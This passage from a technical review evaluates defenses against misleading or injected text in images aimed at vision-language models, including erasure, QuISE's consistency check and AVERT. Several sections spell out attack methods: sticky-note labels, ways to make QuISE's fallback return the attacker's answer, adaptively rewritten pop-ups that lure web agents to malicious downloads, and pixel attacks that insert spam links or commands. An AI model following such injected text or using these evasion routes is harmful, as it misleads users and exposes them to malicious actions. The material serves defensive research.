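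A more direct test is to look for text again after erasure. Wang and colleagues ran CRAFT on the output of several erasers and measured its recall of the original text:

| Eraser | PSNR (dB) | Text CRAFT still finds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5 |
| EraseNet | 32.30 | 4.6 |
| FETNet | 34.53 | 5.8 |
| CTRNet | 35.20 | 1.4 |
| ViTEraser, with extra pretraining | 37.11 | 0.39 |
| Text-aware masked image modeling | 37.35 | 0.53 |

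A higher PSNR doesn't always mean that less detectable text remains. FETNet's PSNR is more than 2 dB higher than EraseNet's, but it leaves more detectable text. ViTEraser leaves the least but doesn't have the highest PSNR. CTRNet's 1.4% overstates how well it erases text, because it gets its text locations from CRAFT and so targets the same text that the test detects.

After the best erasers ran, CRAFT could still detect less than 1% of the text it had found in the original images. This is encouraging, but CRAFT had missed 30.5% of the text in those images, and the test can't show whether the erasers removed that part. CRAFT also only locates text, so a VLM could still guess a word from a smudge that no longer looks like text to a detector, particularly if the rest of the scene suggests the word.

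### Margins and leftover strokes

Even a correct detection can leave part of a word exposed. Benchmarks commonly count a word as found when the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of their combined area. A box over only the first half of a word can therefore count as correct. That may be good enough for counting words, but a removal system that erased only that box would leave the other half visible.

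Widening the mask helps prevent this. It also covers the soft edges of letters, where ink blends into the background over a pixel or two. A mask that is too tight leaves a faint outline, which an inpainting network may extend inward as if it were part of the scene. But a wider mask also removes more of the background. Adding 4 pixels on every side of a word 60 pixels wide and 16 high enlarges the masked area by 70%.

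Another option is a stroke mask, which covers only the lines of each character and leaves the background between them for the inpainting network to work from. Pathak, Kaushik and Lall (2024), in *DiffSTR*, compared box and stroke masks in a text remover built on a diffusion model. Masks from a box-drawing system gave 35.81 dB, and masks from a stroke-tracing system gave 36.68 dB. Refining the stroke masks, which left them slightly wider than the letters, raised this to 37.26 dB. Stroke masks work only with good inpainting, though, because filling one with flat gray would redraw the word in gray.

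Erasers can also leave a faint trace of the letters, especially on white backgrounds. Pathak and colleagues report that their system avoids this, but it still can't remove text completely when the mask is incomplete. The color and contrast of the result can also be slightly off where the background has many colors and textures.

### Evidence from medical images

Hospitals have for years had to remove text from medical images before sharing them for research, because X-rays and ultrasound scans often have the patient's name, birth date or record number written into the picture itself. This burned-in text is a useful comparison because a single miss can reveal a patient's identity. No one has tried to hide it, so in that respect it should be easier to remove than attack text. But the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that a date on a chest X-ray can be very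 hard to see, and that people checking by hand easily miss it.

The simplest policy is to erase all text. The tool in *De-identification of medical imaging data* does this, and its developers acknowledge that it can delete information that later users need. Other systems try to erase only text that identifies the patient, much as a defense might try to erase only misleading text. Selective systems like these can also fail by detecting text that should be erased but misclassifying it as text to keep.

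Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models*, tested a system in which a detector locates the text, a reader transcribes it, and a language model decides whether it identifies someone. On 550 images with up to 40 pieces of text each, the version using GPT-4o found 98% of the identifiers with 98% precision. The version using the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 84% to 86% with 72% to 75% precision. Images with identifiers had 3.4 of them on average, so if misses were independent, GPT-4o would miss at least one identifier on 5% to 7% of these images, and the small model would on at least 40%.

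Reading errors had little effect on recall when GPT-4o decided which words to cover. EasyOCR, a standard OCR program, got 29% of words wrong in a preliminary test and GPT-4o only 3%, but swapping one for the other changed recall by less than a point. A system needs a word's location and a rough idea of its meaning to cover it, so small spelling mistakes usually do no harm. The exception was lettering under 12 pixels, where a date such as "20160730" came out as "28168730". The system then no longer recognized it as a date and could leave it in place.

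Kline and colleagues measured how well the masks fitted the text. On 29,876 scans with made-up patient details added, average recall was 93.9% and precision 85.4%, so the masks left some text uncovered and hid a fair amount that wasn't text. The researchers then inpainted the masked areas and used a classifier to identify the type of scan. It scored at least 99.8% with all three inpainting methods, including a simple one that only averages nearby pixels. This is weak evidence that fine detail survived, because a classifier can tell an ultrasound from an X-ray without it.

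*Masking Is Not Enough* (Shrestha, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing legibility by running two OCR programs on the images before and after removal. The programs recovered 38% and 41% of the identifying words before removal, about 0.05% and 0.03% after the words were covered with flat patches, and less than 0.02% after inpainting. These results are not conclusive, because the programs missed around 60% of the words even before removal. The removal system also relied on OCR to find its targets, so any text that OCR missed during both removal and testing would stay in the image but count as removed. In addition, the system had a list of the exact words to look for, which a defense against attack text would never have.

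Flat patches barely lowered accuracy in this experiment, despite the paper's title. Across four medical VLMs, accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 61.9% with the identifiers visible, 61.7% with patches over them and 64.0% after inpainting. Patient details are usually away from the anatomy, so Shrestha and colleagues' result may not apply to a sticker on the object the model is asked about.

The broadest comparison of working systems is a 2024 competition that the US National Cancer Institute ran with two partners. Pei, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge*, report that ten teams processed scans from 322 patients and got between 97.91% and 99.93% of the required actions right. Nearly all of those actions concerned the data fields stored with each image. Only 15 tested the removal of burned-in text, each covering a series of one or more images,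 and a single leftover in a series counted as a failure:

| Team | Burned-in text failures (of 15) | Images wrongly altered (of 29,471) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 (highest overall score) | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 259 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 34 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 864 |
| 8 | 0 | 69 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

The winner failed on 11 of the 15 series with burned-in text, despite an overall score of 99.93%. Across all the teams, the failure rate was 24%. Thoroughness and care didn't always conflict, since team 6 made no errors of either kind and team 7 made many of both. But 15 series are too few to certify a tool, because one that fails on 18% of such series would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of handling all 15 correctly. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) explains that the organizers added burned-in text to only a few images because it is rare in most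 kinds of scan.

Some teams also knew roughly which words to look for, whereas a VLM defense would have no list of the words an attacker might use. Team 1 read all the text with EasyOCR and compared it with the identifiers it had already removed from the data fields.

Pei and colleagues show one system that erased only half of a patient's name and another that removed the label "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describes the patient's position, after mistaking it for personal information. In a third case, the system erased part of the anatomy along with the text. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), which describes one entry, estimates its overall performance at 99.81% but still names burned-in text as the developers' most pressing unsolved problem.

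## Experiments that remove misleading text from images

A removal defense can fail because it misses the attack text or because erasing the text doesn't restore the right answer. In some experiments, the researchers already know where the attack text is, so none is missed. Any remaining errors must come from the erasure or the model.

### Edits at a known location

Before designing QuISE, Lu and colleagues tested which changes to attack text stop it from misleading a model. They used 600 attacked images, 200 each from SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF. They found the added text by comparing each image with its clean original, which a real defender never has, and matching the difference to OCR boxes. Two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, answered the same multiple-choice question about each version of an image.

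Lu and colleagues tried ten edits, all confined to the region with the added text. Five changed how the text looked but kept its wording, and five changed or destroyed its meaning:

| Edit | Changes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Appearance | Mixes in a blur about half as wide as the text is high |
| Low contrast | Appearance | Blends 35% of the background into the letters |
| New font | Appearance | Redraws the same words in an italic serif font |
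| Rotation | Appearance | Tilts the text by 6 degrees |
| Shrinking | Appearance | Halves the size of the text |
| Neutral word | Meaning | Puts in a general term, such as "object" for "pen" |
| Pseudo-text | Meaning | Puts in random letters and digits of the same length |
| Corruption | Meaning | Replaces 40% of the letters and digits with symbols |
| Deletion | Meaning | Inpaints the text with LaMa |
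| Blank patch | Meaning | Fills each box with the average color around it |

Averaged over the two models, the attack lowered accuracy from 88.92% on the clean images to 57.08%, a loss of 31.84 points. The changes to the text's appearance raised accuracy to 64.64%, recovering 24% of the loss, and the changes that altered or destroyed its meaning raised it to 86.57%, recovering 93%.

The 86.57% is an average of five edits, only two of which, deletion and the blank patch, remove text. If no edit scored higher than the clean images, this average implies that those two averaged at least 83% and that neither scored below 77%.

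Lu and colleagues kept the blur light enough to preserve the wording, so it counts here as a change of appearance. Its weak results don't show that a blur heavy enough to make the words unreadable would also do poorly.

Most of the errors in this study probably came from SELF, the hardest of the three benchmarks. On the full sets of attacked images, both models scored over 70% on SCAM and SceneTAP but under 20% on SELF. The study is therefore good evidence that removal works against strong false labels. It doesn't test hidden instructions, where a model might act on a fragment of the text that the edit leaves behind.

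### Replacement words

A neutral word takes the place of the attack text but leaves something readable in the image, which could mislead the model in turn. To find out which words are harmless, Lu and colleagues made four new versions of 1,810 attacked images, 1,010 from SCAM and 800 from SceneTAP. The versions differed in whether the new word was relevant to the question and whether it fitted the picture. Suppose the question is what color a cloth is, and the picture shows a blue cloth near a window. The four kinds of word might then be:

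| | Fits the picture | Doesn't fit the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | "navy" | "orange" |
| Irrelevant to the question | "window" | "theory" |

This time the models wrote short answers instead of choosing from options. When the word was relevant to the question, accuracy was higher if the word also fitted the picture, by 10.28 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.66 for LLaVA-OneVision. When the word was irrelevant to the question, it made little difference whether it fitted the picture. Words irrelevant to both the question and the picture gave the best protection, raising accuracy above the attacked level by 8.40 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.02 for LLaVA-OneVision. This brought both models close to their scores on clean images.

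The gap between "navy" and "orange" shows how much these models rely on text that seems to answer the question, whether or not it is true. But words like "navy" aren't a usable defense, because Lu and colleagues generated them knowing the right answer, which a defender wouldn't know. Some of the words may also have given the answer away.

Readable text does little harm when it has nothing to do with the question. Inpainting can leave meaningless, letter-like marks where a word used to be, so these probably do little harm either, at least for questions about what is visible in a scene.

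The gains are much smaller than the 29 points in the 600-image study, largely because this study left out SELF, so there were fewer errors to correct. It also didn't test deleting the text, so it can't show that replacing a word works better than removing it. In a later test, the full QuISE defense came within 0.9 to 2.5 points of Localized Deletion, a version that erases the selected text instead of replacing it. The choice between the two therefore seems to matter little on attacked images.

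### Photographs with the word covered

SCAM provides a similar test with real handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues made the "word covered" version of each photograph by painting over the sticky note in its own color. Both versions come from the same shot, so only the word differs. The rise in accuracy after covering the word therefore measures how much masking can help if it misses no text.

Covering misleading text in an image can greatly improve a model's accuracy. The CLIP encoder used in the LLaVA models picked the object over the attack word in 33.9% of the photographs when the word was visible and 99.2% when it was covered. Every vision-language model in the comparison also scored at least 97% once the word was covered.

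These scores are so high partly because the test is easy. The model has only two options, and once the word is gone, nothing in the photograph supports the wrong one. Even a rough impression of a clock is enough to choose "clock" over "taxi". The notes also lie beside the objects, so the patch hides only paper. A defense that blurred some of the object's detail could score just as well on this test and still cause errors on a harder question.

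For the dataset's third version of each photograph, Westerhoff and colleagues put the attack word back on the covered note in a standard computer font. This version helps show whether printed labels, which are much easier to produce in bulk, are a fair substitute for handwriting. Across the 99 CLIP-type models, printed words lowered accuracy by 36 points on average and handwritten ones by 26. VLMs were slightly more affected by handwriting, choosing the attack word on an average of 325 photographs with handwritten words and 297 with printed ones.

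Printed labels are a reasonable way to measure how easily text misleads a model, but they are an easier test of removal than handwritten ones, because detectors find print more easily.

### Automatic detection and blur

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested a complete removal defense, in which software finds the text and then erases it. They included it only as a comparison, at a reviewer's suggestion. Their own method, also called Dyslexify, changes the CLIP encoder and leaves the image unaltered.

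CLIP's image encoder contains hundreds of units called attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the image into a summary of the whole. Dyslexify ranks the heads by how much of their attention goes to patches with text. Starting from the top of the ranking, it switches off each head if doing so improves accuracy on images with misleading text, and it stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point. In the five models tested, it switched off 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads.

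The test images came from ImageNet-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object and animal. Hufe and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class on each one, at a random position and in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial. The removal defense then processed each image in three steps:

1. PaddleOCR's text detector outlined each piece of text.
2. The software converted each outline into a rectangle of pixels.
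3. It applied a Gaussian blur to that rectangle and left the rest of the image unchanged.

The blur used a window 51 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 25 pixels. A pixel at the side of the window counts about 60% as much as the one in the center, so the blur is close to a plain average over a 51-pixel square. This destroys lettering of ordinary size.

Five CLIP models, from the small ViT-B to the very large ViT-bigG, then classified the images. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

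| Model | Clean | Clean, blur | Attacked | Attacked, blur | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.36 | 74.32 | 46.94 | 68.52 | 66.84 | 67.86 |
| ViT-L | 79.76 | 79.48 | 51.90 | 75.12 | 72.22 | 74.30 |
| ViT-H | 83.74 | 83.88 | 54.08 | 79.98 | 75.34 | 80.00 |
| ViT-G | 83.24 | 83.20 | 46.70 | 79.56 | 68.76 | 78.48 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.06 | 84.94 | 61.90 | 80.84 | 78.64 | 80.52 |

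Blur raised ViT-B's accuracy under attack from 46.94% to 68.52%, slightly above Dyslexify's 66.84%. It beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and recovered 79% to 90% of the accuracy lost to the attack. These are net figures, so blur may also have turned some right answers wrong. The result is more credible because Hufe and colleagues had no reason to favor blur over Dyslexify, their own method.

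On clean images, blurring changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Some ImageNet photographs contain text, such as watermarks and copyright tags, and the defense would have blurred any text it found. This did almost no harm because a model can recognize an animal without the watermark.

Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring requires running a detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify alters the model once. But Dyslexify protects only the encoder's summary of the image. VLMs such as LLaVA also use information from individual patches, through which attack text can still reach the language model. Blurring destroys the text before the encoder receives it, so there is more reason to expect its benefit to carry over to VLMs, though this experiment didn't include any.

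Methods that work inside the encoder have since improved. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identify the text-reading heads without labelled images. Across five models of the same sizes, one version of their method averaged 76.7% on a new set of synthetic attacks, compared with 71.4% for Dyslexify, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. This 5.3-point lead is similar to the 4.4-point average lead that blur had over Dyslexify in the earlier test. But the images were different and the main comparison has no text-removal baseline, so it isn't clear whether blur would still score higher.

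### Why this test favors removal

The ImageNet-100 test is easy for a removal defense because the labels are short, in common printed fonts, and not deliberately hidden. A detector has little text to find in each image, and that text resembles its training data. Hufe and colleagues also tested Dyslexify on three sets of photographs with real sticky notes, where it raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. They give no results for blur on those photographs, so the paper doesn't show how well blur works on handwriting.

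The random positions help too. A label sometimes lands on the object by chance, but a deliberate attacker could put it there every time.

The labels had also lowered these models' accuracy by 23 to 37 points, so a defense could recover a lot. It could recover far less on a model like GPT-4o, which SCAM's notes barely misled.

The task matters most because object classification never requires reading text (*t* is 0 in the break-even rule). This test therefore can't penalize a defense for blurring a word that the answer depends on. The clean scores show that blur is harmless when the model has to identify an object, but they don't measure its effect when the model has to read a label.

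### The remaining gap

Even with the text blurred, accuracy was 3.7 to 5.8 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. The detector may have missed some labels or parts of labels. The blurred labels may also have hidden part of the object, or the blur itself may have caused errors.

The results for blur and Dyslexify together suggest that labels that escaped the blur did not cause most of the remaining errors. When every label was legible, Dyslexify recovered between 60% and 73% of the lost accuracy. If labels that escaped the blur were causing the remaining errors, adding Dyslexify should have corrected a similar share of them, which for ViT-B would be a gain of about 4 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 0.66 points for ViT-B, fell for three other models, and rose by only 0.02 points for ViT-H.

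This suggests that most of the gap comes from lost picture content rather than missed text. If so, a better detector would help only a little on these images, while inpainting might help more by removing the smudge. Neither could restore a part of the animal that the label had covered. The argument is indirect, though, because Dyslexify may work less well on the labels that a detector tends to miss. A direct test would blur randomly placed areas of the same size in clean images and measure how much accuracy falls.

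### Removing text from training data

Lin, He and colleagues (2023) used a control of this kind in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, a study of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train CLIP models. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and the captions often repeated it. When a caption repeats the text in an image, a model can match the two by reading the words, without recognizing anything else in the image.

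Lin and colleagues measured how much CLIP relied on text in images by inpainting all the text they could detect and recalculating how well each image matched its caption. The average score fell from 0.3358 to 0.2974. As a control, they inpainted other areas of the original images, using text outlines from different pictures, and the score fell only to 0.3260. Lost pixels therefore account for about a quarter of the drop, and the rest comes from losing the words. Some images matched their captions better without the text, which suggests that the text had been a distraction.

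Lin and colleagues also trained new models, each on 12 million selected images. The model trained only on images without detected text scored 40.9% on ImageNet, compared with 36.0% for one trained on a random selection and 12.9% for one trained only on images with text. But when the researchers trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions, on three million images without text, its accuracy on questions about written words was 13.65%, compared with 15.36% after training on a random selection.

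Discarding every picture with text also wastes useful ones. For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION images by hand. About 40% had text that matched the caption, but about half of those also had visual content that matched it. For example, a photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" still shows what a wine bottle looks like. Their method masks the text, recalculates the match between picture and caption, and discards the half of the images that match worst. Training then uses the original, unmasked versions of the rest. With a pool of 64 million images, this raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%.

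Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested the effect on misleading labels directly. The team, at Apple, started with 1.1 billion captioned images and found text in about 40% of them with the CRAFT detector. They trained one CLIP model on all the images, another on the same images with the detected text blurred, and a third on only the 0.7 billion images in which CRAFT found no text. They then tested the models on ImageNet photographs, with and without the name of an easily confused class printed on each:

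| Training images | Accuracy, no added label (%) | Accuracy, misleading label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.66 | 35.73 |
| All, with detected text blurred | 68.34 | 45.78 |
| Only those without detected text | 70.77 | 68.78 |

The labels lowered the score of the model trained without pictures containing text by only 2 points, compared with 33 points for the model trained on everything. Blurring the text in the training pictures helped much less than leaving those pictures out, probably because a blurred picture keeps any words the detector missed, and its caption may still repeat the text, so the model can still learn to read. Leaving a picture out removes all its words even if the detector finds only one.

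None of these studies tests text removal as a defense for a model in use. Cao and colleagues left the misleading label fully legible, and their model was protected because it had never learned to read well. Their approach also requires training a new encoder, which someone who uses a VLM through a company's interface can't do. Because they didn't blur the attack text, their 45.78% doesn't conflict with the much better results that Hufe and colleagues got by blurring the attacked images themselves. Maini and colleagues masked text only to decide which pictures to keep. Lin and colleagues did give edited images to a trained model, but the text they removed was ordinary web text rather than an attack, and they measured how well the images matched their captions, not whether the model answered correctly.

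## Experiments that compare answers with and without the text

A system that only removes text answers from the edited image even when the question depended on the erased text. A consistency check can catch such cases. QuISE, a system by Lu and colleagues, is the main test of this method against readable attack text.

### How QuISE chooses an answer

QuISE doesn't know whether an image contains attack text, so every image goes through the same steps:

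1. The VLM answers the question about the original image. Call this answer *y*₀.
2. The VLM transcribes the text it can see, and an OCR program, PP-OCRv6, draws boxes around text. QuISE matches the transcribed words to the boxes.
3. The VLM selects each piece of located text that might influence its answer to the question.
4. LaMa inpaints the selected text. This text-free image serves only to help choose replacement words.
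5. For each selected piece, QuISE draws up a shortlist from a fixed pool of abstract words, leaving out any that overlap with the original text, the question or the answer options. The VLM compares each candidate with the question and the text-free image, and rejects any that might be relevant to either. QuISE keeps two words, preferably with quite different meanings.
6. A text-editing network writes the new words into the picture, which gives two edited images.
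7. The VLM answers the question about each edited image. Call these answers *y*₁ and *y*₂.

The final answer *ŷ* follows this rule:

*ŷ* = *y*₁ if *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both valid and *y*₁ = *y*₂

*ŷ* = *y*₀ otherwise

A valid answer fits the task's format and is neither blank nor a refusal. QuISE also returns *y*₀ if it finds no text to edit, if two shortlists don't yield two suitable words, or if any other step fails.

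Lu and colleagues measure the overhead as two edited images per question, but the method also calls the VLM for other steps. With one piece of text to edit, it needs at least six calls: one for the original answer, one to transcribe the text, one to select from it, one to check the replacements, and two for the edited images. The total rises if there are several pieces of text, if each candidate word needs its own call, or if the first shortlist fails. An image without text needs only two calls, and one with only irrelevant text needs three. The rule uses *y*₀ only when the edited answers disagree, so a system could save a call by not requesting it when they agree.

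### A clock and a price tag

For each of these steps, the table shows the clock with the "taxi" note and a jar with a correct $4 label. The replacement words are made up.

| | Clock | Jar |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is this object? | How much is this jar? |
| Original answer | Taxi | $4 |
| Selected text | "taxi" | "$4" |
| Replacement words | "theory", "custom" | "theory", "custom" |
| Answers on the edited images | Clock, clock | $3, $6 |
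| Final answer | Clock | $4 |

The jar's price was only on the label, so both answers about it are guesses. If the VLM output a refusal instead of a price, QuISE would still return $4, because a refusal isn't a valid answer.

QuISE gets the jar wrong if both guesses land on the same wrong price. If the VLM picks at random from *k* prices each time, the chance of this is (*k* − 1)/*k*², or about 19% with four options. Real guesses are unlikely to be independent, because the same model receives two nearly identical pictures. If it always picks the same option when no price is visible, and that option is right a quarter of the time, QuISE will replace the true price with a wrong one 75% of the time.

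### Recovery and harm

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images. These were the 1,162 SCAM photographs in both a printed and a handwritten version, 1,572 images from SceneTAP and 4,662 from SELF. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under attack without QuISE and then with it, in percent:

| Model | SCAM, printed | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
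| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2 → 99.2 | 89.7 → 98.6 | 71.9 → 89.5 | 17.1 → 63.7 | 46.8 → 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 86.8 → 98.6 | 92.9 → 98.7 | 72.3 → 92.7 | 11.3 → 54.2 | 43.8 → 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.6 → 96.0 | 78.7 → 95.6 | 59.3 → 87.3 | 4.5 → 39.2 | 33.2 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 → 99.4 | 99.1 → 99.7 | 86.8 → 92.4 | 54.8 → 76.7 | 72.7 → 85.8 |

The recovery rate was 73.9% for Qwen2.5-VL, 75.0% for LLaVA-OneVision, 70.3% for InternVL3.5 and 67.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The harm rate was between 0.5% and 1.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL, this means QuISE corrected about 2,700 wrong answers and made about 32 right answers wrong.

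SELF makes up just over half of the images but accounts for 63% to 91% of each model's net gain, so the overall figures depend heavily on it. Its layout also suits a defense that edits text. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) put the attack text in white space they added above and below each picture, to avoid covering anything the model needed, so editing the text can't damage the object. On SceneTAP, which is a better test of text inside the scene, QuISE brought all four models to between 87% and 93%.

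The low scores that remain on SELF are partly due to errors the models make even without an attack. SELF includes questions about exact types of car and aircraft, which are hard even when the image is clean. In a separate test on clean aircraft photographs, InternVL3.5 was right only 41.5% of the time. With QuISE, it still got 36.6% of attacked images wrong, and its recovery and harm rates imply that it had also missed well over half of those images when they were clean. A defense against attack text could not be expected to correct those errors.

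QuISE didn't turn any right answers wrong when the three open models were tested on 3,002 clean photographs of aircraft, food and everyday objects, for a total of 9,006 answers. Many of these photographs probably contain no text, though, and QuISE doesn't alter images without text.

### Prompting and CLIP defenses on the same images

Lu and colleagues also tested artifact-aware prompting, which leaves the image unchanged. They prompted the VLM to look for suspicious text or logos and then answer the question using those findings. This takes much less computation, but it corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors caused by attacks, and its harm rate was between 2.3% and 13.0%.

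Prompting did well when the model was strong and the attack was crude. On GPT-4.1-mini, it matched or slightly beat QuISE on SCAM and SceneTAP. But on SELF, it lowered that model's accuracy from 54.8% to 50.8%, while QuISE raised it to 76.7%. A likely reason is that SELF's text is written to be plausible, so a model looking for suspicious text may miss it. QuISE's selection step checks only whether the text could affect the answer, which is easier.

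Two defenses built for CLIP had lower recovery rates than QuISE. Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to put before each class name, recovered 39.3% of errors with a harm rate of 3.2%. Dyslexify recovered 57.9% with a harm rate of 1.9%. These figures don't show that QuISE is the better defense, because the other two ran on different CLIP models and QuISE ran on VLMs. A CLIP model may fail to name the object even after a defense has dealt with the text. Dyslexify gained 27.6 accuracy points overall, close to the 29.5 to 31.2 that QuISE gained on the three open VLMs.

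### How much agreement proves

To see what the agreement rule contributes, Lu and colleagues varied the number of edits on Qwen2.5-VL. The figures for one edit are averages over three separate runs:

| Rule for accepting the edited answer | Accuracy (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, with no comparison | 79.38 | 76.48 | 0.94 |
| Two edits agree (QuISE) | 78.00 | 73.85 | 0.80 |
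| At least two of three edits agree | 79.47 | 76.70 | 0.92 |
| All three edits agree | 77.37 | 72.43 | 0.72 |

When an attack has caused an error, *y*₀ is wrong, so QuISE recovers the right answer only if both edited images yield it. One edit gave the right answer in 76.5% of these cases, and both did in 73.9%. When that edit gave the right answer, the other did too about 97% of the time. If the two had been independent, both would have been right in only 58% of cases.

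The fallback to the original answer therefore lowered QuISE's recovery on these images by less than three points. Most of the errors QuISE failed to correct would also have remained with a single edit. In those cases, it may have missed the attack text, failed to edit it, or produced an image that the VLM still couldn't interpret.

The drawback of such closely linked answers is that if the VLM misjudges the object in one edited image, it will probably make the same mistake in the other. When *y*₀ is right despite the attack, QuISE does harm only if both edited images lead to the same wrong answer. That happened for 0.80% of these images, compared with a harm rate of 0.94% for a single edit. Comparing the answers therefore prevented only about one in seven of the new errors, although the counts are small (roughly 32 images against 38).

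Agreement between the answers with and without the text is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The comparison is most useful when users ask about prices and signs, and adds little when they only ask what an object is.

### When the fallback favors the attacker

Returning *y*₀ is right for the genuine price tag but wrong for an attack that QuISE has failed to remove. An attacker only needs to make any one step fail, because QuISE then returns the answer the attacker wanted.

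An attacker could try this by using lettering that the VLM can read but the OCR program can't locate, or by including an instruction telling the VLM to leave the attack text out of the transcription. The attacker could also write across the object, so that replacing the words hides part of the object and the two edited answers differ.

A more cautious system could withhold its answer whenever the answers for the edited images disagree. A robot that stops and asks for help is safer than one that follows a forged sign. But this system would also withhold its answer about the genuine price tag, and it would still return the attacker's answer if it failed to detect the attack text.

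Lu and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defense in use. SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF all existed before QuISE, so their images weren't designed to exploit its fallback. The recovery rates apply to attackers who don't know about the defense.

Knowing the defense can help an attacker a great deal. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed AI web-browsing agents pop-ups with harmless-looking requests, such as "Verify you are human", whose buttons led to malicious pages or downloads. A language model then rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defense. The agents completed the harmful action in about 92% of cases on average across 10 defense set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive the page's code.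 The defenses were detectors, checks on the agent's actions, and changes to its prompt. None of them removed text, so the result doesn't show how well QuISE would do, but it is a good reason not to rely on tests with fixed attacks.

### AVERT's comparison inside the model

Attackers can also hide a command in an image without readable text, by making small changes to many pixels that push the model towards a chosen output. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defends against this with a consistency check that edits the model's internal data rather than the image.

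As a VLM writes an answer, attention heads in its language model use image tokens, the lists of numbers that represent parts of the picture. AVERT first records what is normal for each head on 273 clean images. For a new image, it finds the directions (combinations of these numbers) that deviate most from normal. It can then remove those directions from the image tokens in every layer, which deletes whatever information they carry and leaves the rest.

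Those directions also carry some legitimate information, so AVERT removes them only if the model's answer seems to depend on an attack. To find out, it takes the answer the model has already given and recalculates how probable the model finds it under different conditions. Let ℓ(*q*) be the log-probability of one token of the answer given the user's question *q*, let ℓ⁻(*q*) be the same quantity after AVERT has removed the unusual directions, and let *q*′ be an unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The two scores are:

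Likelihood collapse = average of ℓ(*q*) − ℓ⁻(*q*) over the three tokens that drop most

Question independence = average of ℓ(*q*′) − ℓ(*q*) over the first four tokens and three unrelated questions

If either score reaches its threshold, AVERT discards the answer and has the model write a new one with the unusual directions removed. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer.

In one example, an altered image of a street makes Qwen2-VL answer that two zebras are standing in the woods, whatever the user asks. The likelihood collapse is 5.91, which means the affected tokens become about 370 times less probable without the unusual directions, and this is above the threshold of 3.59. The question independence is −1.79, just above the threshold of −1.98, because the zebras remain a fairly likely answer even to unrelated questions. AVERT flags the answer, and the model then describes a street scene.

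Nguyen and colleagues tested AVERT against four kinds of pixel attack, which made models output fixed text, add spam or malicious links to their answers, or issue commands to other software. Utility is the score on 13 ordinary benchmarks as a percentage of the score without the defense:

| Model | Attack success, no defense (%) | Attack success, AVERT (%) | Utility kept (%) | User's question answered (%) |
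|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1 | 0.6 | 98.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 | 0.2 | 98.0 | 70.4 |
| LLaVA | 90.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 98.5 | 64.2 |

The last column covers only two of the four kinds of attack and uses a language model as the judge. It shows that although AVERT blocked nearly every attack, the user still didn't get a satisfactory answer in 30% to 40% of cases. Often the question was about something not in the picture, and the repaired model described it anyway.

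The thresholds are meant to flag at most 5% of answers on clean images. On the development data, AVERT flagged 5.2% of these answers and 99.5% of successful attacks. It flagged long answers more often than short ones. Utility is high because most clean answers pass through unchanged. DiffPure, a defense that regenerates every image with a diffusion model, cut attack success to zero but kept only 67.5% to 89.3% of utility, partly because it erases fine print.

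Adaptive attacks worked better against AVERT than ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues tuned images for Qwen2-VL so that the attack would survive the removal of the unusual directions. These attacks succeeded in 25.8% of tests when the attacker didn't know the user's question and 22.9% when the attacker did. Tuning the images to stay below the two thresholds as well greatly weakened the attack, which then succeeded in at most 8 of 48 cases even without a defense. AVERT stopped only one of those eight.

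All of these attacks changed pixels, so the results don't show that AVERT protects against readable text, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Of the 273 images that define what is normal, 120 are scene text, documents or charts, so a handwritten note may not stand out as unusual. The wrong answer "taxi" also depends on the question, since it would be a very unlikely reply to "What is 17 plus 25?" Both of AVERT's scores could therefore be low. A written instruction to give the same reply to every question might be easier for AVERT to catch, but this needs testing.

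AVERT also needs access to the model's internals, and it roughly doubled the average time per question, from 2.0 to 4.25 seconds.

### Looking for unstable answers

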